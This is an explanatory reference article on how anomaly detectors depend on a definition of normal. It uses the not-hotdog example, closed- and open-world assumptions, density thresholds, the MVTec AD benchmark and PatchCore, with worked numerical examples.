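# Why anomaly detection depends on a clear definition of normal: the not-hotdog detector and the closed-world assumption

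## What do normal, closed world and open world mean in anomaly detection?

Anomaly detection is the task of finding inputs that do not fit an expected pattern, such as a defective part on an assembly line, a fraudulent payment or a photograph of the wrong thing. The word "anomaly" has no meaning until someone defines what counts as normal. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of this and several related tasks, illustrates the point with a "not-hotdog detector", which also exists as a phone app. This detector defines hotdogs as normal, so steaks, rice, cats and dogs are all anomalies, although a steak has more in common with a hotdog than with a cat. French and American hotdogs are equally normal. Yang and colleagues would ideally treat "hotdog" as one homogeneous concept, so the detector does not need to tell the sub-classes apart.

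"Normal" here means whatever the task defines as acceptable or expected. It does not refer to the normal distribution in statistics, and what is normal need not be common. If a factory defines scratched bottles as unacceptable, they are anomalies even when most of its bottles are scratched.

### How a detector turns normal examples into a decision

A developer first collects examples of normal inputs, in this case photographs of hotdogs, and fits a model to them. The model then assigns each new input an anomaly score, which rises as the input looks less like the training examples. The developer sets a threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores above it. Training doesn't require examples of anomalies, such as photographs of steaks, which makes the method attractive when anomalies are rare or nobody can list them in advance.

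Dietterich's lecture slides, *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2021), group the ways to compute an anomaly score into four families. Density methods estimate how probable each input is under the normal data and score a new input x by its surprise, A(x) = −log P(x). Distance methods measure how far x lies from the nearest training example. Reconstruction methods train a network to compress and rebuild normal inputs, then score x by how much the rebuilt copy differs from the original. Quantile methods draw a boundary around most of the training data and score x by where it falls relative to that boundary.

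Dietterich illustrates the density case by fitting a two-dimensional bell-shaped distribution to 100 points whose two features tend to rise together. The centre of the cloud gets a surprise of about 2.2, and the point (3, −2) gets about 9.6. Neither of that point's coordinates is unusual on its own, since the first is about one standard deviation from its mean and the second about two. The point scores high because it is high on one feature and low on the other, which is rare in the training data.

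A high score therefore means that an input differs from the training data in the features the model measures, but the input may still fit the definition of normal. Dietterich lists "nuisance novelty", unfamiliarity that does not matter to the task, as a weakness of density methods, and irrelevant features as a weakness of distance and reconstruction methods.

To measure how well a detector works, researchers run it on inputs for which they already know the answer. Suppose a not-hotdog detector scores five images as follows (the numbers are invented):

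| Image | Correct answer | Anomaly score | Flagged at threshold 0.4 | Flagged at threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hotdog | normal | 0.1 | no | no |
| Hotdog with mustard | normal | 0.2 | no | no |
| Steak | anomaly | 0.5 | yes | no |
| Hotdog buried in onions | normal | 0.6 | yes | no |
| Cat | anomaly | 0.9 | yes | yes |

Recall is the share of anomalies that the detector flags. At a threshold of 0.4, it flags both the steak and the cat, so recall is 100%. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags, here one hotdog in three, or 33%. At a threshold of 0.7, the detector no longer flags the onion-covered hotdog, so the false positive rate falls to zero, but it also misses the steak, so recall falls to 50%.

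AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores above a randomly chosen normal input. The table's two anomalies and three normal images make six pairs. The anomaly scores higher in every pair except the steak and the onion-covered hotdog, so AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Random scores would give 50% on average, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. AUROC measures the ranking without setting a threshold, so anyone who installs the detector still has to choose one, and can't tell from the AUROC alone how many false alarms it will produce.

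Papers differ over which class they call positive. In the figures above, anomalies are the positive class. Yang and colleagues instead treat normal examples as positive and use a score that measures confidence in normality. AUROC is the same either way, but a "false positive" in their convention is an anomaly that the detector accepted as normal, not a false alarm.

### The closed-world and open-world assumptions

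Most machine-learning models make a closed-world assumption. Yang and colleagues define this as assuming that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, with each example drawn independently. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) gives the same definition but calls it the "closed-set assumption".

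Other papers define a closed world by its classes. *Open Horizons* (2025) requires every class that a model meets in use to have appeared in training, and gives the example of CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten fixed classes that run from airplane to truck. This definition still holds if a model trained on trucks in clear weather is shown a truck in fog, but the definition based on distributions does not. *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction* (2025) requires all classes and all data distributions to be known and fixed. This fuller definition is the useful one for anomaly detection, where an inspector may be looking for a familiar object with an unfamiliar surface.

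A classifier built on the closed-world assumption cannot reject an input. Denzler, Rodner and colleagues, in *Beyond the closed-world assumption*, describe it as assigning each input to the most plausible of a fixed set of classes. It does this even when the input belongs to none of them, often with high confidence. Yang and colleagues report that some researchers call this behaviour "arrogance" or "agnostophobia".

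Dietterich's group built a system to identify freshwater insects from photographs, as a way to assess the health of streams. It covered 54 classes of interest to the US Environmental Protection Agency and reached about 90% accuracy on them. That figure assumes a closed world, in which every specimen belongs to one of the 54 classes. But the United States has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and a net dragged through a stream also brings up small rocks, leaves and trash. In 2011 the group estimated how well it could separate unfamiliar classes from the 54 known ones, and the equal error rate was 20%. This means that at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, one in five unfamiliar specimens passed as known and one in five known specimens looked unfamiliar. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was not usable until somebody solved this problem.

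The open-world assumption is that inputs of kinds absent from the training data can arrive. Anomaly detection needs this assumption almost by definition. In quality control, for example, Denzler and colleagues point out that nobody can define all future defects beforehand, and even the human expert who supervises the training usually does not know which defects are possible. Yang and colleagues add that in practice the range of possible inputs is seldom completely open. Anomaly detection only flags anomalous inputs, but some researchers use "open-world learning" for systems that also group the inputs they have rejected into new classes and learn those classes.

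### Where the terms come from

The terms "closed world" and "open world" are older than their use in machine learning. Reiter introduced them in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977), a report that became a book chapter in 1978, to describe how a computer should answer questions from a database. An airline's database lists the flights that exist. If it has no entry for an Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, a reader concludes that the flight does not connect them. This conclusion relies on the closed-world assumption that whatever does not follow from the records is false. Under the open-world assumption, the missing entry does not show whether the flight connects the two cities.

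Reiter shows the difference with a small table of teachers and students, asking which of four teachers do not teach student B. An open-world system returns no names, because the table lists only who teaches whom. A closed-world system returns the two teachers with no entry for B, which is what most people would expect. Adding the negative facts to the table would fix the open-world answer, but they usually far outnumber the positive ones. In a review that shares the paper's title, *On Closed World Data Bases*, Imielinski (1999) called the two readings equally reasonable. Reiter stressed that the closed-world answer assumes total knowledge of the subject, with "no gaps in our knowledge", so the choice between the readings depends on whether that condition holds.

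In databases, the closed-world assumption is that anything missing from the records is false. In machine learning, it is that every input will be of a kind found in the training data. The two assumptions can have opposite effects. Reiter's closed-world database returns "no" for the unlisted flight, whereas a closed-world food classifier cannot reject the cat and labels it as the dish it most resembles.

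Although an anomaly detector belongs to the open world in the machine-learning sense, it works much like Reiter's closed-world database. It treats whatever it cannot match to its normal examples as not normal. Reiter's condition that knowledge must be complete also applies to the detector. If the training photographs leave out some acceptable kind of hotdog, the detector may well flag that hotdog along with the steaks.

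### Semantic shift, covariate shift and the neighbouring tasks

An input can differ from the training data in what it is or in how it looks. A steak in place of a hotdog is a semantic shift. A pencil sketch of a hotdog is a covariate shift, because the appearance changes but the category doesn't. Let X be the input and Y its category, and let P and P′ be the distributions in training and in use. Under semantic shift, P(Y) ≠ P′(Y) and P(X) changes too, while under covariate shift, P(X) ≠ P′(X) but P(Y) = P′(Y).

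Anomaly detection covers both semantic and covariate shift. Yang and colleagues call the two branches semantic and sensory anomaly detection, and they place industrial inspection in the sensory branch because a scratched bottle is still a bottle. Brighter lighting also causes a covariate shift, but no inspector would reject a bottle because of it. Domain generalization, a neighbouring line of research, aims to build models that keep working through such changes. Whether an input is an anomaly therefore depends on the definition of normal and can't be determined from the kind of shift alone.

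In the scheme of Yang and colleagues, the neighbouring tasks differ from anomaly detection in fairly small ways. Novelty detection poses the same problem as semantic anomaly detection but treats the unfamiliar input as material for learning, while anomaly detection tends to treat it as a possible error or fraud. Open-set recognition must also sort the familiar inputs into classes, whereas anomaly detection treats them all as one normal class. Out-of-distribution detection also involves both sorting and rejecting, but its tests usually take the unfamiliar inputs from another dataset, while tests of open-set recognition hold back some classes of a single dataset.

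Some researchers define these terms differently. Salehi and colleagues define anomaly detection by its unfiltered training data, which may contain anomalies, while novelty detection starts from clean examples. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) defines a novelty as a sample from a new region of a normal distribution that changes over time, which would make a novelty normal. Miyai, Yang and colleagues later updated the 2021 survey in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) and found that open-set recognition had merged into out-of-distribution detection, while sensory anomaly detection was thriving.

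### MVTec AD, the standard industrial test

Much of that work on sensory anomalies uses one dataset, MVTec AD, from the machine-vision company MVTec. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) still describes it as the standard benchmark for unsupervised industrial anomaly detection. It has 5,354 high-resolution images in 15 categories. Ten are objects, such as bottles, cables, hazelnuts, screws and toothbrushes, and five are textures: carpet, grid, leather, tile and wood. The 3,629 training images show only items without defects. The 1,725 test images show items both with and without defects, and annotators have marked every defect pixel by pixel.

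The dataset contains 73 types of defects, made by hand to imitate those that occur in real production, such as scratches, dents, contamination, and bent or missing parts. The items were photographed under tightly controlled light, which was deliberately varied for some objects.

Each category in MVTec AD is a separate task with its own definition of normal. *OpenOOD* (2022), a paper on a benchmark that includes MVTec AD, notes that detectors handle one category at a time. Researchers then average the results over the 15 categories. The individual tasks are small. According to *Mahalanobis PatchCore*, the bottle category has 209 training images and 83 test images, 63 of which show defects. The toothbrush category has 60 training images and 42 test images, only 12 of which show a toothbrush without defects, so one false alarm raises the false positive rate by more than eight percentage points.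 Defective items make up nearly three quarters of the whole test set, far more than a working factory would tolerate. This proportion does not affect AUROC, but it does affect the share of alarms that are genuine.

### Nominal and actual unknown space

A test set of this kind contains unknowns, in the sense that the detector has never seen a defect before the test begins. Somebody nevertheless chose them. Two working labels help to separate the chosen unknowns from the rest; both are this reference's own and not established terms. The nominal unknown space is the set of unseen inputs that the task description and its test set provide for. The actual unknown space is the set of all inputs unlike the training data that can reach the detector in use, whether they are anomalous or still acceptable. ("Nominal" has its everyday sense of "on paper" here. Dietterich and some others use the word for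 normal data.)

For the bottle category, the nominal unknown space consists of the kinds of damage that appear in the test images. On a real bottling line, the actual unknown space might also include a type of crack that nobody thought to produce, a glove on the conveyor belt, dust on the camera lens, and slightly greener but acceptable glass from a new supplier. The nominal unknown space can also include things that the actual one is unlikely to contain. A common test in out-of-distribution research trains a model on handwritten digits and tests it on pictures of clothing, but Dietterich remarks that a system trained to read postal codes is unlikely to receive a picture of clothing.

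## How does the definition of normal decide what counts as an anomaly?

A developer who decides that hotdogs are normal still has to say which pictures of hotdogs count. The definition could cover any depiction of a hotdog, only realistic photographs, or only photographs that show a hotdog and nothing else. The table applies each definition to the same six pictures. In the table, "hotdog" means a sausage in a bun, and the French hotdog is assumed to appear alone.

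| Input | Any depiction of a hotdog | Realistic photo of a hotdog | Photo of a hotdog alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a French hotdog | normal | normal | normal |
| Hotdog on a plate with chips (photo) | normal | normal | **anomaly** |
| Sketch of a hotdog | normal | **anomaly** | **anomaly** |
| Empty bun | anomaly | anomaly | anomaly |
| Corn dog | anomaly | anomaly | anomaly |
| Cat | anomaly | anomaly | anomaly |

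Only the sketch and the plate with chips change labels. The sketch becomes an anomaly once the definition requires a photograph, and the plate becomes one when the hotdog has to be alone. The corn dog, a sausage fried in batter on a stick, is an anomaly in every column because of the assumption about buns. If the developer counted corn dogs as hotdogs, a photo of one by itself would be normal in all three columns. So the definition has to specify what counts as a hotdog as well as what kind of picture is normal.

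Changing the labels also changes a detector's measured performance, even if its output stays the same. Suppose a detector flags the sketch, the empty bun, the corn dog and the cat. Under the second definition, it makes no mistakes. Under the first, the sketch is a false alarm, and since it is one of three normal pictures, the false positive rate is 33%. Under the third, the detector misses the plate with chips, so it finds four of the five anomalies, a recall of 80%.

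Yang and colleagues instead assume that their not-hotdog detector will receive only realistic images, so a sketch has no label. A developer who makes this assumption has no reason to test the detector on sketches, and won't learn what it does when a user uploads one.

Similarity between pictures does not determine which ones are anomalies either. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a detector for which cats are normal and dogs are anomalies. A dog whose fur matches a cat's in colour and texture can be closer to that cat, pixel by pixel, than cats of different breeds are to one another. If the developer had instead defined white animals as normal, a white dog would be normal and a black cat would be an anomaly.

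### Common items and acceptable items

A detector that learns from examples instead of a written definition treats whatever is common in those examples as normal. This works as long as the common items are acceptable and the rare ones are not, but a factory can easily produce common items that are unacceptable and rare ones that are acceptable.

A hypothetical bottling line fills 1,000 bottles in a shift. Of these, 690 are flawless green bottles, 10 are flawless amber bottles, and 300 are green bottles scratched by a misaligned guide rail. The specification allows both colours but not scratches. A developer trains a detector on all 1,000 bottles and sets it to flag the rarest 1%. It flags the 10 amber bottles and passes the 300 scratched ones, so every alarm is false and recall is zero.

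Removing the scratched bottles from the training data makes scratches unfamiliar, so the detector can flag them. But amber bottles make up only 1.4% of the remaining 700, so a detector that flags the rarest 2% of normal bottles still rejects them. To accept amber bottles, the developer has to add more amber examples or choose features that ignore colour.

Ruff and colleagues describe training data that contain undetected anomalies as a mixture, P = (1 − η)P⁺ + ηP⁻. Here P⁺ is the distribution of normal items, P⁻ is the distribution of anomalies, and η is the share of anomalies in the data, which is 0.3 on the bottling line. One of their examples is an industrial machine that was already degrading, unnoticed, during data collection.

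Some researchers call rare but acceptable items "outliers" and reserve "anomaly" for items that come from a different distribution. If cats are normal, a LaPerm, a rare breed, is an outlier and a dog is an anomaly. Ruff and colleagues mention this distinction but drop it because the methods for detecting both are essentially the same. That makes sense when choosing an algorithm, but whoever responds to the alarms still needs the distinction, since the LaPerm is a cat and the amber bottle is fit for sale.

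Some researchers still assume that anomalies are rare. *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (2024) justifies its method on the grounds that anomalies typically occur less often than normal data. Many intrusions are rare in this sense, but an attack that floods a network with requests can produce more traffic than the legitimate users.

Valko (2011), in *Adaptive Graph-Based Algorithms for Conditional Anomaly Detection and Semi-Supervised Learning*, wanted to find possible medical errors in patient records. He points out that a typical anomaly detector would pick out patients with less common diseases or unusual collections of symptoms, which does not help find errors. He therefore compared each treatment decision with past decisions for patients in a similar condition. In his illustration, the usual dose of a drug rises with age, and a young patient receives a high dose. That dose is common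 overall because many older patients get it, but it is unusual for someone of that age.

The definition of normal in this example includes context, so the detector checks whether a dose is common for the patient's age rather than whether it is common overall. Ruff and colleagues write this as a conditional density p⁺(x | t), where t is the context. For example, a mean daily temperature below freezing would be an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but not in Antarctica. However, a conditional density measures only how usual something is. Valko hypothesized that unusual decisions may be due to errors, and he asked 15 critical care experts to evaluate his methods.

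Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025), in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, observe that without an explicit definition of normality, domain experts often decide where normal data end and where noise and anomalies begin, tailoring these boundaries to their own application. In a few settings, normal behaviour is defined in advance, and Ruff and colleagues mention some laws of physics, which define it exactly, and legal rules, which people write down. Elsewhere, the process that produces the data is usually too complex to define this way, so developers have to estimate normal behaviour from data.

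### Anomalies as regions of low density

Researchers usually define "uncommon" mathematically as "low density". Density is probability per unit of size, such as a centimetre of width or a unit of volume in a space of many features. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, start from the idea that anomalies are not concentrated. They let Q be the unknown distribution that produces the data and μ a known reference measure that gives every region of possible inputs a size. The density h(x) is the probability Q gives to a small region around x, relative to the size μ gives to that region. An input is anomalous if h(x) ≤ ρ, where the developer chooses the threshold ρ.

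Ruff and colleagues apply the same idea to the normal data alone. If p⁺ is the density of normal data and τ is the threshold, the set of anomalies is A = {x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ}. One way to choose τ is to pick a small share α and find the smallest region that holds at least 1 − α of the normal data. If the normal data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and α = 5%, this region runs from −1.96 to 1.96.

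If the training data contain only normal items, α is also the false positive rate, because the detector is built to flag that share of them. The normal items it flags are the rarest ones, such as the amber bottles. Ruff and colleagues suggest a larger α for medical diagnosis and fraud detection, where missing an anomaly has serious consequences, and advise against it for monitoring systems, where the large volume of data would produce many false alarms.

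An input can have a low density because of how its features combine, as Dietterich's point (3, −2) does. Röchner and colleagues show that benchmarks can easily fail to test for this. They compared a deliberately crude rule with four established or recent methods on ADBench, a large collection of benchmark datasets. The rule scores an input by the share of its features that fall in the lowest or highest 5% of the training values. It had the second-best average rank, and its results did not differ statistically from those of the other four. But unlike a density threshold, it cannot flag a point in the middle of a ring of normal points.

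### What the reference measure assumes

Developers know they are choosing a threshold, but they often don't notice they are also choosing a reference measure, μ. Steinwart and colleagues stress that the two together define the anomalies. They add that many popular algorithms, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly use a uniform μ, so that equal ranges of the measured features count as equal in size.

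Steinwart and colleagues also show that finding low-density regions is equivalent to a classification problem. Suppose a developer labels the real examples +1, draws artificial examples at random from μ and labels those −1. The developer mixes them so that the real examples make up a share s = 1/(1 + ρ) of the total. With ρ = 0.25, for instance, there are four real examples for each artificial one. At any point x, the probability that an example is real is

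s·h(x) / (s·h(x) + 1 − s),

and this exceeds one half exactly when h(x) > ρ. The best possible classifier for telling real examples from artificial ones therefore draws the same boundary as the density threshold. The artificial examples stand in for anomalies, which makes μ a guess about where anomalies occur.

Using a uniform μ means guessing that anomalies are equally likely everywhere. Ruff and colleagues describe this as a default for when nothing better is known. They note that a more informed guess can improve detection if it is accurate, for example when an industrial machine has typical ways of failing or when doctors already know the likely disorders.

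A uniform μ over pixel values is an odd guess for photographs. It makes the typical anomaly look like television static, when a not-hotdog detector is far more likely to receive a picture of a cat. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) explains that, on the traditional view, estimating the normal region directly is better than training a classifier against uniform noise. Its experiments suggest that this view does not extend to deep networks for images when the examples of anomalies are ordinary photographs.

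A developer cannot detect a bad choice of μ from unlabelled test data. Steinwart and colleagues would ideally measure a detector's error as the size of the region where its boundary disagrees with the true one. They know of no method that estimates this from a test sample with guaranteed accuracy, and strongly believe that none can exist. The classification error is a workable substitute because μ is known, so a developer can calculate how often the detector accepts artificial examples. But this error only measures how well the detector separates the data from μ. It does not show whether μ resembles the anomalies that matter to the user.

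### Why density alone does not settle the matter

Whether a distribution is uniform also depends on which quantity the developer records. Suppose a machine makes square metal rods with widths x between 0 and 1 cm, and wide rods are more common than thin ones, with density p(x) = 2x. An inspector could record the width, the cross-sectional area y = x², or the fourth power z = x⁴, which is proportional to the rod's stiffness in bending. All three contain the same information, since any one of them determines the other two.

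Changing the scale changes the density because it stretches some ranges and squeezes others. The new density is the old one divided by the slope of the new scale. For area, the slope is 2x, so the density is 2x/2x = 1 for every rod. For z, the slope is 4x³, so the density is 2x/4x³ = 1/(2x²), or 0.5/√z, which is highest for the thinnest rods.

| Width of rod | Density on the width scale | Density on the area scale | Density on the z scale |
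|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cm | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.5 cm | 1.0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 cm | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

A detector that flags the 5% of rods with the lowest probability density would flag those thinner than about 0.22 cm if it used widths, and those thicker than about 0.97 cm if it used z. No rod would be flagged in both cases. If the detector used areas, all the rods would have the same density, so no threshold could separate them.

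Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that a similar reversal is possible for a very wide range of data. They propose that a detector with unlimited data and a perfect model should give the same answer after any continuous, reversible change of coordinates, since the measurements still describe the same object. Density thresholds violate this principle. If the density is above zero throughout a convex region, some change of coordinates makes it constant, as y = x² does for the rods. Another change, which needs to alter only one coordinate, can give each point almost any positive density an adversary chooses. With two or more features, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution exactly the same.

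Researchers had earlier found that density models trained on CIFAR-10 images did not flag SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, as unfamiliar. Several explanations attributed this failure to inaccurate density estimates. Le Lan and Dinh argue from their proofs that even a perfect estimate would not guarantee success.

They also construct an image of 15,625 pixels in which a density threshold and a human viewer would probably pick out different anomalies. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. A viewer would probably call the white pixels the anomalies. But the shades of black spread over a range of colour values 1,000 times as large as the range for white, so the density is about 0.001 for both. Any density threshold that flags the white pixels therefore flags the black ones too, and only the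 dark grey pixels can be flagged on their own.

*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) describes a similar failure. Its search learns the density of ordinary "background" events and looks for a signal where that density is low. After a change of variables, the background distribution closely overlaps the signal, and the search fails.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely design input features to defeat a detector. They add that cameras, image processing and downsampling transform the data in ways nobody fully understands, and that developers seldom justify their choice of representation.

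The proofs also assume that normal data have nonzero density everywhere in the space of possible inputs. Where normal items never occur, the density is zero on every scale, so a perfect model would flag an input there whichever scale the developer chose. If normal rods are never 2 cm wide, for example, a rod of that width would be an anomaly by width, area or stiffness. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that collections of images are fully separate in this way, because even slight random noise makes them overlap. But if the overlap is tiny, only an extreme change of coordinates would reverse the ranking by density, so their argument is strongest for anomalies that resemble normal items.

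### Can a meaningful choice of features remove the arbitrariness?

Developers choose features for a reason, and good features rule out many absurd results. But width, area and stiffness are all meaningful, and using one rather than another changes which rods count as anomalous. The right choice depends on whether the customer needs the rods to fit a hole, have a certain weight or carry a load. Choosing the features is therefore part of defining normal, even when a network learns them from data. Le Lan and Dinh similarly argue that the problem can persist even if the features contain only information relevant to the task, because each feature can still be rescaled separately.

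They see more promise in density ratios, which divide the density of the normal data by the density of a "background" distribution that represents the anomalies. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the factor cancels in the ratio. Suppose anomalous rods are equally likely to have any width between 0 and 1 cm. On the width scale, the background density is 1, so the ratio is 2x. On the z scale, the normal density is 0.5·z^(−1/2) and the background density is 0.25·z^(−3/4), so the ratio is 2·z^(1/4), which is again 2x.

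The ranking no longer depends on the scale, but the developer must state how the anomalies are distributed. This background distribution serves the same purpose as Steinwart and colleagues' reference measure, except that the developer now chooses it explicitly. Another developer who expected anomalous rods to be mostly thick would get a different ranking from the same data.

A written specification avoids the problem. A rule that accepts rods between 0.3 and 0.9 cm wide accepts the same rods when an inspector restates it as areas between 0.09 and 0.81 cm², and it accepts them no matter how common they are. But this works only when someone can write such a rule, and nobody can express "looks like a hotdog" as a range of pixel values.

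### Swapping normal and anomalous in a pathology test

The definition of normal also affects how hard the anomalies are to find. Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology*, tested this by swapping the normal and anomalous classes. They took 56 images of normal tissue, each 2,048 pixels square, divided each image into 64 grid cells and drew circles on it to imitate differences in the density of biological cells. Each grid cell had a 75% chance of containing a circle in the dense pattern and a 25% chance in the sparse pattern. The experiment did not involve any disease.

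Cui and colleagues trained 23 detection methods on 24 images with one of two patterns, dense or sparse, and tested them on 16 images of each. They then swapped the patterns and repeated the experiment. The mean AUROC was 0.792 when the dense pattern was normal, but 0.551 when the sparse pattern was normal, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. Both means cover all 23 methods and four ways of choosing which training checkpoint to use.

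The averages hide large differences between methods. The table shows five methods, each at a point in training chosen without examples of anomalies.

| Method | Basis of the anomaly score | AUROC, dense pattern normal | AUROC, sparse pattern normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaDiM | distance from a bell-shaped distribution of features | 0.949 | 0.953 |
| PatchCore | distance to the nearest stored normal features | 0.836 | 0.516 |
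| UniAD | error in reconstructing the image's features | 0.953 | 0.199 |
| FastFlow | estimated density of the image's features | 1.000 | 0.030 |
| SkipGANomaly | error in reconstructing the image | 0.352 | 0.648 |

PaDiM works equally well whichever pattern is defined as normal. FastFlow ranks the test images perfectly when trained on dense images, but almost completely backwards when trained on sparse ones. Its AUROC of 0.030 in the second case means that a sparse image scored higher than a dense one in about 97% of pairs, even though sparse images were defined as normal. FastFlow gave sparse images the higher scores under both definitions. SkipGANomaly's two AUROCs add up to exactly 1, which is what would happen if it ranked the test images the same way whichever pattern it had trained on.

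The gap must come from how the methods represent the images and what they learn from them, not from how common the patterns are. A dense image has 48 circles on average and a sparse one has 16, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 in each case, so their counts hardly ever overlap. A detector that counted circles and flagged unfamiliar totals would be almost perfect under either definition.

Cui and colleagues suggest that dense patterns may be easier to learn because almost every small section of a dense image contains a circle, so an empty section is strong evidence of an anomaly. They add that reconstruction methods may learn some normal patterns poorly and still reproduce some abnormal ones well.

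The argument about small sections does not fit the main result very well, because the figures of 0.792 and 0.551 come from whole images that the researchers shrank to 256 by 256 pixels. When they cut the images into 64 tiles and scored each tile separately, the gap was much smaller, at 0.603 against 0.528. Dense and sparse images are also symmetrical at the tile level, since about a quarter of the tiles in a dense image are empty and about a quarter of those in a sparse image contain a circle.

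The results for individual methods are uncertain because the researchers tested only 16 images of each pattern and used default settings instead of tuning each method to the data. Averaging over 23 methods reduces the effect of any one method's peculiarities, but all of them were trained and tested on the same few images. In the same study, the methods averaged 0.888 on two industrial inspection tasks, hazelnuts and tiles, so the low scores don't mean that the methods are weak in general.

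## How does a detector acquire its definition of normal?

When nobody can write an exact rule for what counts as normal, developers have to define it another way. They can collect normal examples, add examples of other things, name the differences that do not matter, or describe a normal item in words. All four methods rest on assumptions that developers seldom write down.

### Learning from normal examples alone

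A memory-bank detector stores small pieces of normal images and compares every new image with them. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such detector, PatchCore, which several later systems build on.

PatchCore starts with a network already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The developer passes each normal image through this network without training it further. The network's middle layers divide the image into a grid of overlapping patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers, its features. PatchCore then averages each patch's features with those of its neighbours, usually in a three-by-three block, so that small shifts in position matter less. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes a version with 784 patches per image,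 or about 200,000 for a typical category of 200 to 300 training images.

Searching through all of these would be slow, so PatchCore keeps only a subset, between 1% and 25% of them in the main experiments. It builds the subset one patch at a time, each time adding the patch whose features lie farthest from those already kept. To score a new image, it measures the distance from each of the image's patches to the nearest stored patch. The image's anomaly score is the largest of these distances, after a small adjustment, so one strange patch is enough to give the whole image a high score.

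Real patches have many features, but suppose a single number for colour describes each patch. The training images contain five green patches, at 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 2.0, and one amber patch at 9.0. If PatchCore can store three patches and starts with 1.0, it adds 9.0 next and then 2.0. Suppose it then tests a green bottle with a brown stain, with patches at 1.3, 1.9 and 5.0. Their distances to the nearest stored patches are 0.3, 0.1 and 3.0, so the bottle scores 3.0. An amber bottle with patches at 8.8 and 9.1 scores only 0.2.

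The amber bottle passes although amber was rare in training, whereas a density threshold could well have flagged it. PatchCore's definition of normal is therefore closer to "resembles something in the training set" than to "is common". This helps with rare but acceptable items, but it also makes mistakes in the training set more harmful. If a scratched bottle is mistakenly included among the normal examples, the selection rule is likely to keep the scratch because it is unlike the other patches, and similar scratches may then pass.

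How common a patch is among normal items still has some effect on the score. The adjustment raises the score when the nearest stored patch is isolated, which Roth and colleagues interpret as a sign that the stored patch was already rare among normal items. The version in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* omits this adjustment but averages the distances to the nine nearest stored patches, so a single unrepresentative patch affects the score less. In both versions, an amber patch with few similar patches in storage is less protected from a high score than a green one with many.

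PatchCore reached an average AUROC of 99.1% on MVTec AD when it kept 25% of the patches and 99.0% when it kept 1%. A combination of three networks using larger images reached 99.6%. At the best threshold, the 25% version misclassified only 42 of the 1,725 test images. But finding that threshold requires labelled examples of defects, which a factory with only normal images does not have.

### Why the training images are only half of the definition

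PatchCore's training images determine which patches are acceptable, and its pretrained network determines which differences between patches matter. If the network gives a flawless patch and a faintly discoloured one the same features, PatchCore can't tell them apart, whatever normal images it is trained on. Roth and colleagues identify the method's main limitation as its dependence on how well the pretrained features transfer to the new task.

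They chose the network's middle layers because the deepest layers produce features suited to sorting everyday photographs into classes, which has little to do with finding a scratch. The deepest layers also blur the location of small details. In their tests, middle layers performed better than shallower or deeper ones. The choice of layer is therefore part of the definition of normal, like the choice between measuring a rod's width and its stiffness.

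PatchCore compares each patch with stored patches from anywhere in the training images. PaDiM, an earlier method that did well in the pathology test with circles, compares it only with patches from the same position. PatchCore therefore works better when items are not aligned in the same way. But it assumes that what is acceptable in one place is acceptable in another, except to the extent that a patch's features include its surroundings. That assumption suits a sheet of leather better than a circuit board, where a good component can be in the wrong slot.

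Developers often enlarge a small training set by adding altered copies of its images, such as rotated or mirrored ones. Roth and colleagues did not do this on MVTec AD, because it requires knowing which alterations leave an item in its class. A good hazelnut is still good when rotated, but a bottle with an upside-down label may be defective. Each altered copy widens the range of variation the detector treats as normal, so whoever makes the copies has to know the item's specification first.

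### The Not Hotdog app

The real Not Hotdog app learned from examples of both hotdogs and other things. It began as a joke in *Silicon Valley*, an HBO comedy series about a technology start-up, which then had the app built. Its developer, Tim Anglade, announced in a forum post, *How HBO Silicon Valley built "Not Hotdog"*, that the app tells users whether the object in front of them is a hotdog. HackerNoon's *Building Not Hotdog with Turi Create and Core ML in an Afternoon* reports that Anglade had a prototype working within hours by using Google's Vision API, an online image-recognition service. Making the app work on a phone in airplane mode took him several more months. The finished version used the machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and Keras, according to O'Reilly's *"Not hotdog" vs. mission-critical AI applications for the enterprise*.

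The app's network is a two-class classifier. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, and training pushes this number towards one end for hotdogs and the other for everything else. An anomaly detector would have needed only photographs of hotdogs. A classifier was still a sensible choice, because photographs of pizza and salad are free and plentiful, unlike photographs of rare factory defects. With both kinds of example, the network only has to learn what separates a hotdog from other food, rather than everything about how hotdogs look.

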